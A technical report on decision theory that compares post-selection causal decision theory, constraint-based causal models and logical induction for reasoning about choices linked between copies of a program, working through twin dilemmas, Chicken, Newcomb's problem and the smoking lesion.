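A logical node has no such limits. In Yudkowsky's gated version, any output the agent supposes carries over to the twin with probability g, however unusual it is. If g is 0.95 and an unrelated program would cooperate 1 per cent of the time, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting about 1.00. The link is about as reliable as in the first agreement-node example, but the recommendation is now to cooperate instead of defect.

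Which answer is better depends on where q comes from. If q reflects something the agent knows about the twin alone, for example that a technician has probably tampered with the twin's machine so that it defects, she should weigh that against the link, as the agreement node does. But if q reflects a general belief that programs like theirs rarely cooperate, it applies equally to her own program. In supposing that she cooperates, she has already supposed that this is one of the rare cases, so applying the belief at full strength to the twin makes the link look weaker than it is.

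Newcomb's problem is much less sensitive to the prior because the stakes are unequal. Suppose an agreement node with an error rate of 1 per cent links the agent's act to the prediction, and the predictor fills the opaque box for only one person in a thousand. Taking one box then raises the probability of a full box to 0.09, so taking one box is worth about $90,000, while taking both is worth about $1,010.

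### Disagreement and the game of Chicken

The same node can represent a tendency to differ if the agent fixes its value at 0. Fixing it at 0 with error rate e has the same effect as fixing it at 1 with error rate 1 − e, so one formula covers both cases. In the twin dilemma, a tendency to differ strengthens the case for defecting. With q = 0.5 and e = 0.05, an agent who post-selects on disagreement expects 4.8 from defecting and 0.15 from cooperating.

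In the game of Chicken, the direction of the link determines the answer. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares to drive on. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3 | 1 |
| Agent dares | 4 | 0 |

Let m be the probability that the drivers match, whichever act the agent chooses. Swerving is worth 3m + (1 − m) = 1 + 2m, and daring is worth 4(1 − m) = 4 − 4m. Daring is better when m is below 1/2. Both acts are worth 2 when m is 1/2, so even a very weak link is enough to make one act better. If q = 0.5 and e = 0.05, post-selecting on disagreement makes daring worth 3.8 and swerving 1.1. Post-selecting on agreement makes daring worth 0.2 and swerving 2.9.

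However, shared code alone would not make the drivers tend to differ, because two deterministic copies of a program give the same output when they have the same input. For the outputs to differ, the program would have to receive an input that distinguishes the drivers, such as which side of the road each is on, or one driver's program would have to compute the other's answer and reverse it.

Without such a source, post-selection on disagreement can lead to a crash. Suppose both drivers use postCDT with the same symmetrical graph, q = 0.5 and the node fixed at 0. Each concludes that daring is evidence that the other will swerve, so both dare, crash and get 0. The model was wrong about the drivers because fixing its node did not make them choose differently.

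### Choosing first and conditioning afterwards

PostCDT sets the act before conditioning on the agreement node, and its recommendation depends on that order. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) shows that conditioning and intervening do not commute when the intervention is on an ancestor of the node used for selection. In the paper's example, a treatment affects an outcome, which affects who enters the sample. If we intervene first, the treatment changes who is in the sample, but if we select first, we fix a group of people and then imagine going back to give those same people a different treatment.

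If the twins' agreement node is perfectly reliable and each act is equally likely at the start, half of the matching pairs are two cooperators and half are two defectors. If we keep only these pairs and then make the agent cooperate in all of them, the twin's act does not change, so the twin still cooperates in only half. The same is true if we make the agent defect, so defecting has the higher expected payoff, 3 against 1.5 for cooperating.

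PostCDT first makes the agent cooperate and then discards the pairs that don't match, which leaves only cooperating twins. When it makes her defect, it keeps a different set of pairs, with only defecting twins. This is why cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 1.

In experiments, selection usually happens before the intervention. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) models such studies with two linked copies of a causal graph, one for the world before the intervention, where selection takes place, and one for the world after it, where observation takes place. Any variable that the intervention does not affect keeps its earlier value. A study of the twins designed this way would find that making one of them cooperate does not affect the other.

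Intervening before conditioning often gives absurd advice. Suppose a clinic records only the patients who survive. If we set the treatment and then condition on appearing in the records, every treatment, even a poison, has a perfect survival rate. The traveller in *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* survives if he goes to a different city from Death. If he sets his choice of city and then conditions on his survival, both cities look perfectly safe, even when he knows that Death nearly always goes to Damascus. An agent who may fix any node she likes can assume away any bad outcome. Garrabrant does not say which graph to use, which is a serious gap because the procedure gives sensible advice only if something justifies holding the chosen node fixed while the act varies.

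### What could hold the agreement node fixed

In *W as the Edge of a Wedge*, a paper in the philosophy of physics, Huw Price (2024) distinguishes between correlations that merely result from selection and correlations that would survive a change in one of the variables. In his example, Ivy College admits only students who excel at sport or study, so a poor athlete there must be a good scholar. Holly is a track star at the college who struggles with her grades. It doesn't follow that she would have had better grades if she had been less athletic, because the college would then not have admitted her.

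Price then imagines that Fate decreed at Holly's birth that Ivy would admit her. In that case, she would have been a good scholar if she had not been an athlete, since nothing else could have got her in. The admissions policy and the statistics are the same as before, but now her admission would not change if her athletic ability did. Price calls the correlation counterfactually fragile in the original case and robust in this one. He uses the distinction to argue that certain puzzling correlations in quantum physics come from fixed conditions on a common effect, but the logic of the example does not depend on the physics.

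PostCDT needs the agreement node to be like Holly's admission under Fate. It arguably is for two exact copies on reliable machines. If the agent's program had returned something else on this input, the twin's program would have returned the same thing, because one computation cannot have two results. Nothing guarantees agreement in this way between two friends who usually make similar choices. If one of them acted out of character, their choices would most likely stop matching.

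The error rate e can represent a weaker link, but a record of past matches isn't enough to estimate it, because unrelated strangers who usually cooperate also match often. A graph of the strangers' decisions should have no agreement node.

A further puzzle is how agreement between computations can be an effect of anything. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price 2026) gives a reason not to take the arrows too literally. Suppose the binary digits of π and Euler's number carry no information about each other. If we compare the two numbers digit by digit and keep only the positions where the digits are not both 1, a 1 in either number means a 0 in the other. The selection has created a dependence between mathematical facts, although no digit causes anything.

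Price calls a variable a "Correlator" if holding it fixed creates a dependence, whether or not it is a common effect in the causal sense. He also observes that the cases a selection leaves out need not exist. For example, someone who prepares every run of an experiment in the same initial state has selected from a larger set of possible runs, most of which never happen. The mismatched twins in an agreement-node model can also be cases that never happen. If the twins are exact copies, a mismatch is impossible, but the agent can still include it in her model before she has worked out what the program does.

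A commenter on *postCDT* proposed a similar interpretation and thought it removed the oddity Garrabrant had complained about. On this view, the hidden common effects are logical facts, and the physical runs of a computation jointly cause the fact about its output, which reverses Yudkowsky's arrows. Post-selection then amounts to conditioning on logic being consistent, or on a computation having the same result everywhere. This gives a reason to fix agreement nodes but not survival nodes, because it is logically necessary that two runs of a program match, but not that a traveller lives.

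The comment also sketches a way to find the nodes. Physics, viewed as one very large computation, contains the agent's computation and a predictor's, which includes a simulation of the agent. The agent's computation therefore appears twice. The modeller adds a node for the result of each appearance, gives both nodes a common child that shows whether they are the same, and fixes the child at "same". If the agent and the simulation also share a sorting routine, that match needs no separate node, because the match between the agent and the simulation already covers it.

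The commenter regards this method as very incomplete. A robot's computation moves with the robot. If the definition of running a program is loose enough, a rock runs almost any program, a problem the commenter associates with the philosopher David Chalmers. A predictor may also reason about the agent's program without simulating it, and a search for copies would then miss the link. The commenter thinks the difference between simulating and abstract reasoning should not affect a decision.

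Even if the node has a good interpretation, a causal theorist can reject the order of operations. An agent who knows that M is 1 knows an effect of her act before she chooses. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such knowledge creates no new problems for causal decision theory, and that some of the apparent problems are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which concern what would have been the case. That diagnosis fits the agreement node, because people can accept the same probabilities and the same value of M and still disagree about whether the twin's act or the agreement would have changed if the agent had chosen differently.

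### Priors that count twice

Post-selection also changes probabilities that the modeller meant to leave alone. The calculations in the rest of this discussion are original to this report. Suppose a modeller believes that each twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 and that the two always match, and so enters 0.9 for each act and fixes a perfectly reliable agreement node at 1. Before post-selection, both twins cooperate with probability 0.81 and both defect with probability 0.01. Once the mismatches are removed, the probability that both cooperate is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, rather than the intended 0.9.

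Conditioning on agreement counts one belief twice. It multiplies the odds for the two acts, so odds of 9 : 1 on each become 81 : 1, as if two independent witnesses had testified to the same fact. With three copies the odds would be 729 : 1. To end with a probability of 0.9, the modeller has to enter 0.75 for each of the two acts. Before conditioning, this gives 0.5625 for joint cooperation and 0.0625 for joint defection, and 0.5625/0.625 is 0.9. The inputs then don't match her beliefs about either twin, and she has to change them whenever she adds another copy.

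This may explain a correction at the top of the comment, where the commenter thanks another reader for pointing out that the literal suggestion fails unless one of the nodes, the agent's decision, is deterministic. The commenter doesn't explain why, but a possible reason, based on the arithmetic, is that conditioning on agreement cannot make an already certain act more probable and only makes the other act match it.

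PostCDT partly meets this condition. Its second step sets the agent's act, so her prior for that act drops out of each calculation. The prior for the twin's act remains, as does the distortion between any two linked acts that the agent doesn't set, such as those of two other copies.

The distortion can change what the agent does. Suppose that the twins each cooperate with probability 0.9 and that the agreement node has an error rate of 0.1. If the modeller enters 0.9 for the twin, cooperating is worth 2.96 and defecting is worth 3.00, so the agent defects. The modeller must instead enter about 0.777 for each twin to make their probability of cooperating 0.9 after post-selection. With that input, cooperating is worth 2.91 and defecting is worth 2.11, so the agent cooperates.

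The commenter's other suggestion for putting postCDT into practice is to correct the distortion by sampling. The agent generates many complete outcomes from her causal graph, uses a logical inductor to estimate the probability of each kind of outcome, and randomly discards overrepresented outcomes until the proportions match those probabilities. In a thousand samples from the first example, about 810 would have both twins cooperating, 10 would have both defecting, and 180 would be mismatched. If the inductor assigns probability 1 to the twins matching and 0.9 to cooperation, the agent keeps the 10 joint defections and 90 of the joint cooperations.

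Only a tenth of the samples remain, and the proportion would shrink with more copies. The method also depends on the inductor already having learned how the acts are related. The commenter, who hadn't examined the method closely, worried that the inductor and the causal graph might interact oddly.

### The smoking lesion with copies

Cutting the arrows into the act should preserve causal decision theory's answer to the smoking lesion problem, which is to smoke. Garrabrant noticed that an agreement node can prevent this. Step 1 cuts the arrows into the agent's act but not those into her twin's act, so information can flow from her act, through the fixed agreement node and the twin's act, to the twin's causes. He called this a bug or possibly a feature.

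Suppose half the population has the lesion, and people with it smoke with probability 0.8 while the rest do so with probability 0.2. An agent without a copy cuts the arrow from the lesion to her act, so the probability that she has the lesion stays at 0.5 whether she smokes or not.

Now she has an identical twin who has the lesion if and only if she does, and a perfectly reliable agreement node is fixed at 1. If she smokes, her twin must smoke too. The arrow from the lesion to the twin's act is still there, so the twin's smoking is evidence that they both have the lesion, and the probability that they do rises to 0.8. With two such twins, the odds of the lesion are 16 : 1, a probability of 0.94.

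The effect is large enough that her choice depends on the number of copies. If smoking is worth 1 and having the lesion is worth −10, an agent without copies gains 1 by smoking. With one copy, smoking gives her −7 and abstaining gives her −2, so she abstains, even though the copy's existence doesn't affect her health.

Part of the rise comes from counting the prior twice, as in the previous example. With one copy, post-selection raises the model's probability that a person with the lesion smokes from 0.8 to 0.94. The modeller can restore 0.8 and 0.2 by entering rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and can make similar corrections for more copies. These corrections lower the probability that a smoking agent has the lesion, but it still depends on how many copies she has.

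| Copies besides the agent | Probability of the lesion, original rates | Probability of the lesion, corrected rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.78 |

The corrected figures approach 0.8, the value an evidential decision theorist would get by conditioning on a single act. PostCDT cuts only one arrow, and with each added copy that arrow is a smaller share of those that carry information about the lesion. This fits Garrabrant's suggestion that the theory may behave like causal decision theory for an agent with no copies and like evidential decision theory once copies are involved.

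Also cutting the arrows into every copy's act would bring the probability of the lesion back to 0.5. But the modeller would first have to know which acts come from the same computation as the agent's, and if she knew that, she could have drawn a single logical node above them all. It is also unclear how to treat a twin who is only similar to the agent, because an arrow is either cut or left in place.

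Garrabrant did not try to repair the fault. He thought the proposal had little philosophical motivation, and that causal theories add nothing to evidential decision theory, whose problems lie elsewhere. He considered postCDT an ugly fix for a hole in causal theories, though it was the theory he would probably consider if he were working on such theories.

The commenter was more hopeful and did not consider the smoking lesion an illuminating test. The commenter reported that postCDT falls short of the best result in problems where the agent observes something that depends on her decision, but comes closer to it as the number of linked copies grows.

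## The link as a constraint that excludes impossible combinations

To link two choices with an agreement node, the modeller has to draw the node as their effect and fix its value, and fixing the value can change probabilities she meant to keep. She can encode the link more directly by stating that some combinations of choices cannot occur. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, extend causal models with rules of this kind, which they intend for non-causal relations such as the one between a weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms. They do not discuss decision theory, and the applications to linked choices below are original to this report.

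### Equations, allowed states and disconnection

In these models, a variable has an equation instead of a table of probabilities. The equation gives the variable's value from the values of the others. Background variables have no equations, and their values are given. Beckers and colleagues add a set of allowed states, where a state assigns a value to every variable. A state is a solution of the model if it satisfies all the equations and belongs to the allowed set.

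An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value but leaves the allowed set alone. The constraint between pounds and kilograms therefore still holds after any intervention, as it should, because nobody can give an object a weight in pounds that disagrees with its weight in kilograms. A constraint also has no direction. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) gives the example X₁ − X₂ = 0, which on its own does not imply which variable causes the other. This suits two agents who predict each other, since there is no reason to prefer an arrow in one direction over the other.

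After an intervention, a model may have one solution, several, or none, so we need to distinguish what would happen from what might happen. Something would happen if it happens in every solution, and it might happen if it happens in at least one. If there are no solutions, every claim about what would happen is vacuously true, because no solution contradicts it, and every claim about what might happen is false.

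Suppose two researchers study heatstroke, one recording temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. In the combined model, an equation sets the Celsius temperature equal to a background variable whose value is 35. The Fahrenheit temperature has no equation, but the constraint F = 1.8C + 32 makes it 95. A patient gets heatstroke if the Celsius temperature is at least 40.

If we set Celsius to 40, Fahrenheit becomes 104 and the patient gets heatstroke. If we instead set Fahrenheit to 104, the equation for Celsius still gives 35. The link excludes the combination of 35 °C and 104 °F, so the model has no solution, and the claims that the patient would and would not get heatstroke are both vacuously true.

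Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a new operation, disconnection, which removes a variable's equation without putting a value in its place, so that only the constraints restrict the variable. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, the only solution has Celsius at 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

Under one axiom, a claim about what would happen is true after we disconnect a variable exactly when it is true after we set that variable to each of its possible values in turn. In the temperature example, every Celsius value except 40 is incompatible with 104 °F, so only 40 affects whether the claim is true.

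The axiom belongs to a system that Beckers and colleagues prove sound and complete for models with finitely many variables and values. This means that the formulas provable in the system are exactly those true in every such model. Most of the system comes from Halpern's earlier work on models without constraints. In those models, once we fix all the variables but one, the last variable has exactly one possible value. With constraints it may have several or none, so two weaker axioms replace Halpern's axiom that it has exactly one.

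### Twins who must match

Let A be the agent's act and B her twin's. Suppose that each has an equation setting it equal to the output of their shared code, that the code returns "defect", and that the constraint is A = B. If we set A to "cooperate", the twin's equation still gives "defect", and the constraint excludes that combination. Cooperating therefore has no solution, so it is vacuously true that the agent would get 3 by cooperating, that she would get 0, and that she would get a million. Defecting has one solution, in which she gets 1. An agent who ignores acts without solutions will therefore do whatever the code returns, like the evidential agent who skips acts of probability zero.

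If we disconnect the twin's act first, the twin makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

A causal theorist can object that the constraint doesn't hold for physical acts. Someone who tampered with one machine could make the twins act differently, but nobody can make 40 °C differ from 104 °F. We can answer this by separating each act from the output of the computation behind it. Let K and L be the outputs of the agent's and the twin's computations, with A = K and B = L, and apply the constraint only to the outputs, so that K = L. The equations for K and L still both give "defect".

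| Operation | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Set K | No solution | 1 | No comparison |
| Disconnect L, then set K | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Setting A replaces the equation A = K and so separates the agent's act from her computation. Both outputs remain "defect", so the constraint holds, and the agent gets the causal theorist's answer. Disconnecting L and setting K gives the same answer as a logical node. The two calculations use the same variables, equations and constraint, and the formalism provides no basis for choosing between them.

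One could also keep the constraint on the acts but drop it when someone tampers with a machine. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2019) introduces models for physical systems in equilibrium, and according to Beckers and colleagues, a constraint in these models can apply under some interventions and not others. Such a model would describe the twins' machines well, but it would not help the agent choose, because she would still have to decide whether supposing a different act is like tampering with her machine.

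Beckers and colleagues consider it useful to be able to choose what to disconnect, because this lets a modeller specify how someone carries out an intervention. They describe a point by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and also by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4) and we want its horizontal coordinate to be 4. We could slide it sideways to (4, 4), push it directly away from the origin to about (4, 5.33), or rotate it around the origin to (4, 3). Each movement corresponds to disconnecting a different pair of coordinates. Rotation cannot bring the horizontal coordinate to 6, because the point is only 5 from the origin, so that intervention has no solution.

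Someone who moves the point knows which movement she is making, but the twin has no such knowledge because she does not intervene on either computation. She wants to know what else would be different if her own computation had returned something else, and in choosing what to disconnect she would already be answering that question.

*Decision theory*, a forum post about Pearl's method, identifies a similar gap in ordinary causal graphs. The method works out the consequences of setting a node but doesn't determine which node to set. The post describes three candidates: the agent's act, the physical circuitry that produces it, and the output of her algorithm. The last two lead to different choices in the twin dilemma, just as the physical and logical readings of an intervention on the decision rule do.

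### Constraints that leave several possibilities

Disconnecting a variable can leave it with more than one possible value. Beckers and colleagues consider a patient whose total cholesterol is the sum of three kinds, including LDL, which clogs the arteries, and HDL, which helps to clear them. If we raise the total and disconnect only LDL, LDL rises and the arteries get worse, whereas if we disconnect only HDL, HDL rises and they improve. If we disconnect all three kinds, any amounts that add up to the new total are a solution, so the model does not determine what happens to the arteries. Beckers and colleagues call this an ambiguous intervention, which is an existing term.

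A constraint that two choices differ is unambiguous when there are only two options. In the game of Chicken, if we disconnect the other driver's act, he dares when the agent swerves and swerves when she dares. Swerving is then worth 1 to the agent and daring 4, so she dares.

With three options, the constraint no longer determines what the other program would do. Suppose the agent and another program each take one of three roads, and the other program computes the agent's choice and avoids it. Going left is worth 6 to the agent if the other program takes the middle road and 0 if it goes right. Taking the middle road is worth 4 wherever the other program goes, and going right is worth nothing. If the agent supposes that she goes left, the constraint allows the other program to take either the middle road or the right one, so it doesn't determine whether going left is worth 6 or 0.

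Let p be the probability that the other program takes the middle road when the agent goes left. Going left is worth 6p, so it beats the middle road only if p is above 2/3. The constraint does not restrict p.

To find p, we need to know how the other program avoids the agent. Suppose it first draws a road at random, with probability 0.3 for the left, 0.5 for the middle and 0.2 for the right.

- If it draws again whenever it gets the agent's road, p is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Going left is worth 4.29, so the agent goes left.
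- If it simply goes right whenever it has drawn left and the agent is going left, p stays at 0.5. Going left is worth 3, so the agent takes the middle road.

Drawing again has the same effect as post-selecting on disagreement. Post-selection therefore adds an assumption about the other program that the constraint does not contain.

Some later causal models allow an intervention to have several possible outcomes. Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, replaces each equation with a relation that may allow more than one value, so a coin toss can lead to heads or tails. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, also shows how to add probabilities, by giving each variable a distribution over its values for each combination of its parents' values. His example is an untreated patient who might or might not have recovered if treated.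 A deterministic model has to include a hidden fact that determines whether the patient would have recovered.

A model with these probabilities could include a value for p, whereas Barbero's relations only list the possible values. Neither kind of model contains the link, however. Both keep a variable at its actual value unless it causally depends on what the intervention changes. Barbero defends this with an example in which Bob tosses a coin on a planet far from Alice. If the coin landed heads, we should still take it to have landed heads when we suppose that Alice had jumped. That is right for a coin, but the same principle keeps a distant twin's act fixed and so leads the agent to defect.

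Constraints can also help when the modeller has to estimate probabilities from data. Chen and Darwiche (2024) show in *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* that adding a logical constraint can determine an effect that observed frequencies and a causal graph alone leave undetermined. Their constraints restrict the probabilities that an ordinary causal graph may have, but do not specify what the agent should disconnect when she supposes that her computation had a different output.

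### How constraints and post-selection treat probabilities

A constraint separates possible states from impossible ones without assigning them weights. Probabilities must come from the background variables, which offers a way to avoid counting a belief twice. Suppose a background variable makes the agent cooperate with probability 0.9, and the twin's act has no equation and only has to match hers. Both then cooperate with probability 0.9, as the modeller intended, whereas post-selection gave 0.988. Adding more copies without equations leaves the probability at 0.9.

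The improvement depends on leaving the twin's act without an equation. If the modeller gives each twin an equation with a separate background variable of probability 0.9, the equations disagree 18 per cent of the time, and the model then has no solution. If she discards these cases and rescales the probabilities of the rest, she gets 0.988 again.

Post-selection and constraints also fail in different ways. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* defines the result of intervening and then selecting only if the selected event still has positive probability after the intervention. If the twin is certain to defect and the agreement node is perfectly reliable, agreement has probability zero once we suppose that the agent cooperates. The sampling procedure the paper describes, which generates cases and rejects those that fail the selection, would then reject every case and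 never finish.

In a constraint model, the same certainty becomes an equation that makes the twin defect, so the model has no solution in which the agent cooperates. Any claim about what would happen if she cooperated is then vacuously true, and she could prove, for example, that cooperating would earn her a million. This failure is easier to overlook than a division by zero, which gives her no number at all, because a vacuous truth can look like an ordinary result. Disconnecting the twin's act prevents the failure by discarding what the agent believed about that act, whereas post-selection keeps that belief as the prior q.

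A constraint either allows a mismatch or excludes it, so to represent an unreliable link we add a background variable for a fault, which occurs with probability e. The constraint then requires the twins to match when there is no fault and to differ when there is one. With the twin's act disconnected, cooperating is worth 3(1 − e) and defecting is worth 1 + 4e, so the agent cooperates when e is below 2/7, whatever her prior for the twin's act. At e = 0.05, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 1.20, even if her prior probability that the twin would cooperate is only 0.01. Under PostCDT, she would defect in that case.

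The better answer again depends on where the low prior comes from. If the prior reflects knowledge about the twin alone, disconnecting the twin's act discards that knowledge unless the modeller represents it with another variable.

### Impossible pairs in causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, build the exclusion of impossible combinations into causal decision theory. They consider agents who believe that the past and the laws of nature determine what they do, rather than copies. Simone, for example, is offered a bet on a claim H about the past. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99 per cent confident of H, but she also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet.

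Simone cannot affect whether H is true, so the ordinary causal calculation values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or about $9,900. Yet she could win only if the laws of nature were different. Sandgren and Williamson therefore change the calculation:

1. Exclude every combination of an act and a state of the world that the agent is certain would violate the laws.
2. For each act, rescale her probabilities for the states that remain.
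3. Work out the causal expected utility with those probabilities.

For Simone, the only remaining outcome of betting is a loss of $10, so she refuses.

If the agent in the twin dilemma is certain that a mismatch would violate the laws, the same steps make cooperating worth 3 and defecting worth 1. The theory then agrees with postCDT when the agreement node is perfectly reliable, because both hold the act fixed and discard the states that do not fit it. But this version of the theory excludes nothing when the link is less than certain, so the agent defects even if the twins would differ only once in a million times. Under postCDT, she would usually still cooperate.

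Sandgren and Williamson want to keep the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time poses no difficulty, because every combination of choice and prediction is possible. Solomon's reply, *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, questions whether the theory can recommend taking both boxes in every version of the problem. A predictor whom the laws make infallible looks like a hard case, because once the agent excludes the impossible combinations, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

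## Where the strength of a link comes from

To use any of these models, an agent needs a number for the strength of each link that isn't certain. The number has appeared as an error rate, as the probability that the other player runs her computation, and as the pair a and b, the probabilities that the twin cooperates if the agent cooperates and if she defects. For a link between computations, the number expresses logical uncertainty, since anyone with enough time could run both programs and see whether they match. The agent therefore needs a way to assign probabilities to results she has not yet computed, and to revise them as she computes more.

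### Prices on sentences

One method comes from Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*. They treat a probability as the price of a bet. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The definition has five steps:

1. On each day n, a market posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. The sentences can be about programs, such as "this program returns 0 on input 7".
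2. A slow deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader is a rule that fixes each day's trades as a continuous function of the prices up to that day. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
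4. The plausible values of a trader's holdings on day n are their values under every assignment of true and false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true.
5. A trader exploits the market if these plausible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This condition is the logical induction criterion.

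Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader could buy one share a day, risking only a fixed sum before the proof appeared and then making a guaranteed profit of 50 cents on every further share. A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 once the proof appears.

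The criterion relaxes the standard used in a familiar argument for the axioms of probability. If an agent's probabilities break those axioms, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that she will accept and that together are certain to lose her money. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that she doesn't can do the same, so she could avoid all such losses only if she knew every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from her while risking a limited amount.

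Garrabrant and colleagues require continuous strategies because prices have to respond to trades that depend on prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another has a price in between at which it does neither. They use this fact to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single trader and searches for prices that this combined trader cannot exploit.

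### Learning that two programs match

We can apply these definitions to the twin dilemma by supposing that the agent and her twin play a series of rounds, each with a different input. Let Aₙ be the sentence "the agent's program cooperates in round n" and Bₙ the sentence "the twin's program cooperates in round n". On day n, the agent can calculate

Pₙ(Bₙ | Aₙ) = Pₙ(Aₙ and Bₙ) / Pₙ(Aₙ).

This is her estimate of a, and the same calculation with "not Aₙ" gives b. Early on, the market may price the conjunction above the condition alone, which makes the ratio exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues set the ratio to 1 in that case, and also when the price of the condition is 0.

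Suppose the programs match in every round, nobody has a general proof of this, and by round n each program takes far longer than n days to run. Each sentence "the programs match in round n" is still provable, because a proof can follow both programs to the end, and the sentence itself takes little time to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to $1. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat. The price of a match therefore approaches $1 long before the deductive process has determined either program's output. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

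Two programs' outputs can be nearly certain to match even when each output is hard to predict. Suppose that both programs cooperate in round n exactly when a certain very late digit of π is even, but that they compute the digit by different methods. If no efficient method can predict these digits, even with the help of the market's prices, the price of Aₙ on day n converges to 1/2. The price of "Aₙ and not Bₙ" converges to 0 because the statement is false in every round. The price of "Aₙ and Bₙ" therefore converges to 1/2, and the conditional probability of Bₙ given Aₙ converges to 1. An observer of Yudkowsky's two calculators is likewise unsure what either will display but confident that the displays will agree.

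The estimate is less reliable when the agent is unlikely to take the act. If "Aₙ and not Bₙ" costs 1 cent and Aₙ costs 50 cents, the conditional probability of Bₙ given Aₙ is 0.98. If Aₙ costs 1 cent instead, that probability is 0, although the market still prices a match at about 99 cents. Small errors in the price of an unlikely act can therefore produce a spurious conditional, which is a false belief about an untaken action that persists because the agent never tests it.

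Many links are imperfect. If the programs match in only some rounds and no efficient method can predict which ones, the prices converge to the long-run frequencies. An agent who follows the prices of all four combinations can then tell linked twins from the two strangers who each cooperate 95 per cent of the time.

| | Linked twins | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.9025 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
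| Only the other cooperates | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Probability of a match | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| Other cooperates if the agent does (a) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Other cooperates if the agent defects (b) | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Only the twins' a and b differ, so the expected payoffs calculated earlier favour cooperating with the twin and defecting against the stranger.

The frequency can vary. If the twins match in 99 per cent of easy rounds and 60 per cent of hard ones, and an efficient algorithm can identify the hard rounds, the prices will come to reflect the difference. The prices also come to reflect fixed relations between the two programs. If the twin cooperates whenever the agent does, the price of Bₙ will end up no lower than that of Aₙ, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If the twin always does the opposite, the two prices will sum to about 1, so the method also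 covers programs that tend to disagree.

A simple count of past matches would do worse when results come in large batches. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a group depend on the same unpredictable digit of π. After a very large group turns out true, most of the sentences so far are true, and after a larger false group, most are false, so the overall frequency never settles. They prove that the price still converges to 1/2 if no efficient method can predict the digits. Their test for hidden patterns uses only sentences spaced far enough apart that earlier results come in before later predictions are due. An agent should likewise not treat a thousand matches as a thousand independent pieces of evidence if one unknown setting determined them all.

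All of these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on how long convergence takes, and they show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices on any one day are replaced with nonsense. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about a decision made on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

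An agent who faces her twin only once also has to decide which series her choice belongs to. The sentence "this program returns 17 on input 32" belongs to one series that varies the input and another that varies the output. Similarly, her choice could belong to a series of games against this twin or a series of unrelated games between similar programs. A market could in principle use patterns in all of these series, but an agent with limited time has to choose which ones to examine.

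### Conditioning on an agreement sentence

These prices already reflect whatever link the market has learned, so an agent who conditions on her own act does not need an agreement node. If she has reason to believe in a link that the prices do not yet reflect, she might add one by conditioning every price on the sentence M, "the two programs match".

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about this operation, which they call closure under conditioning. Let Γ be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Let P be a computable logical inductor over Γ, which means that its deductive process eventually rules out exactly those assignments of true and false that are inconsistent with Γ. Then:

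- for any sentence ψ, the conditional prices Pₙ(· | ψ) form a logical inductor over Γ ∪ {ψ}, the theory Γ with ψ added;
- for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, …, the prices Pₙ(· | ψ₁ and … and ψₙ) form a logical inductor over Γ with every ψᵢ added.

The conditional prices here are defined as before, so they equal 1 when the condition has price 0. The theorem does not require the added sentences to be consistent with Γ.

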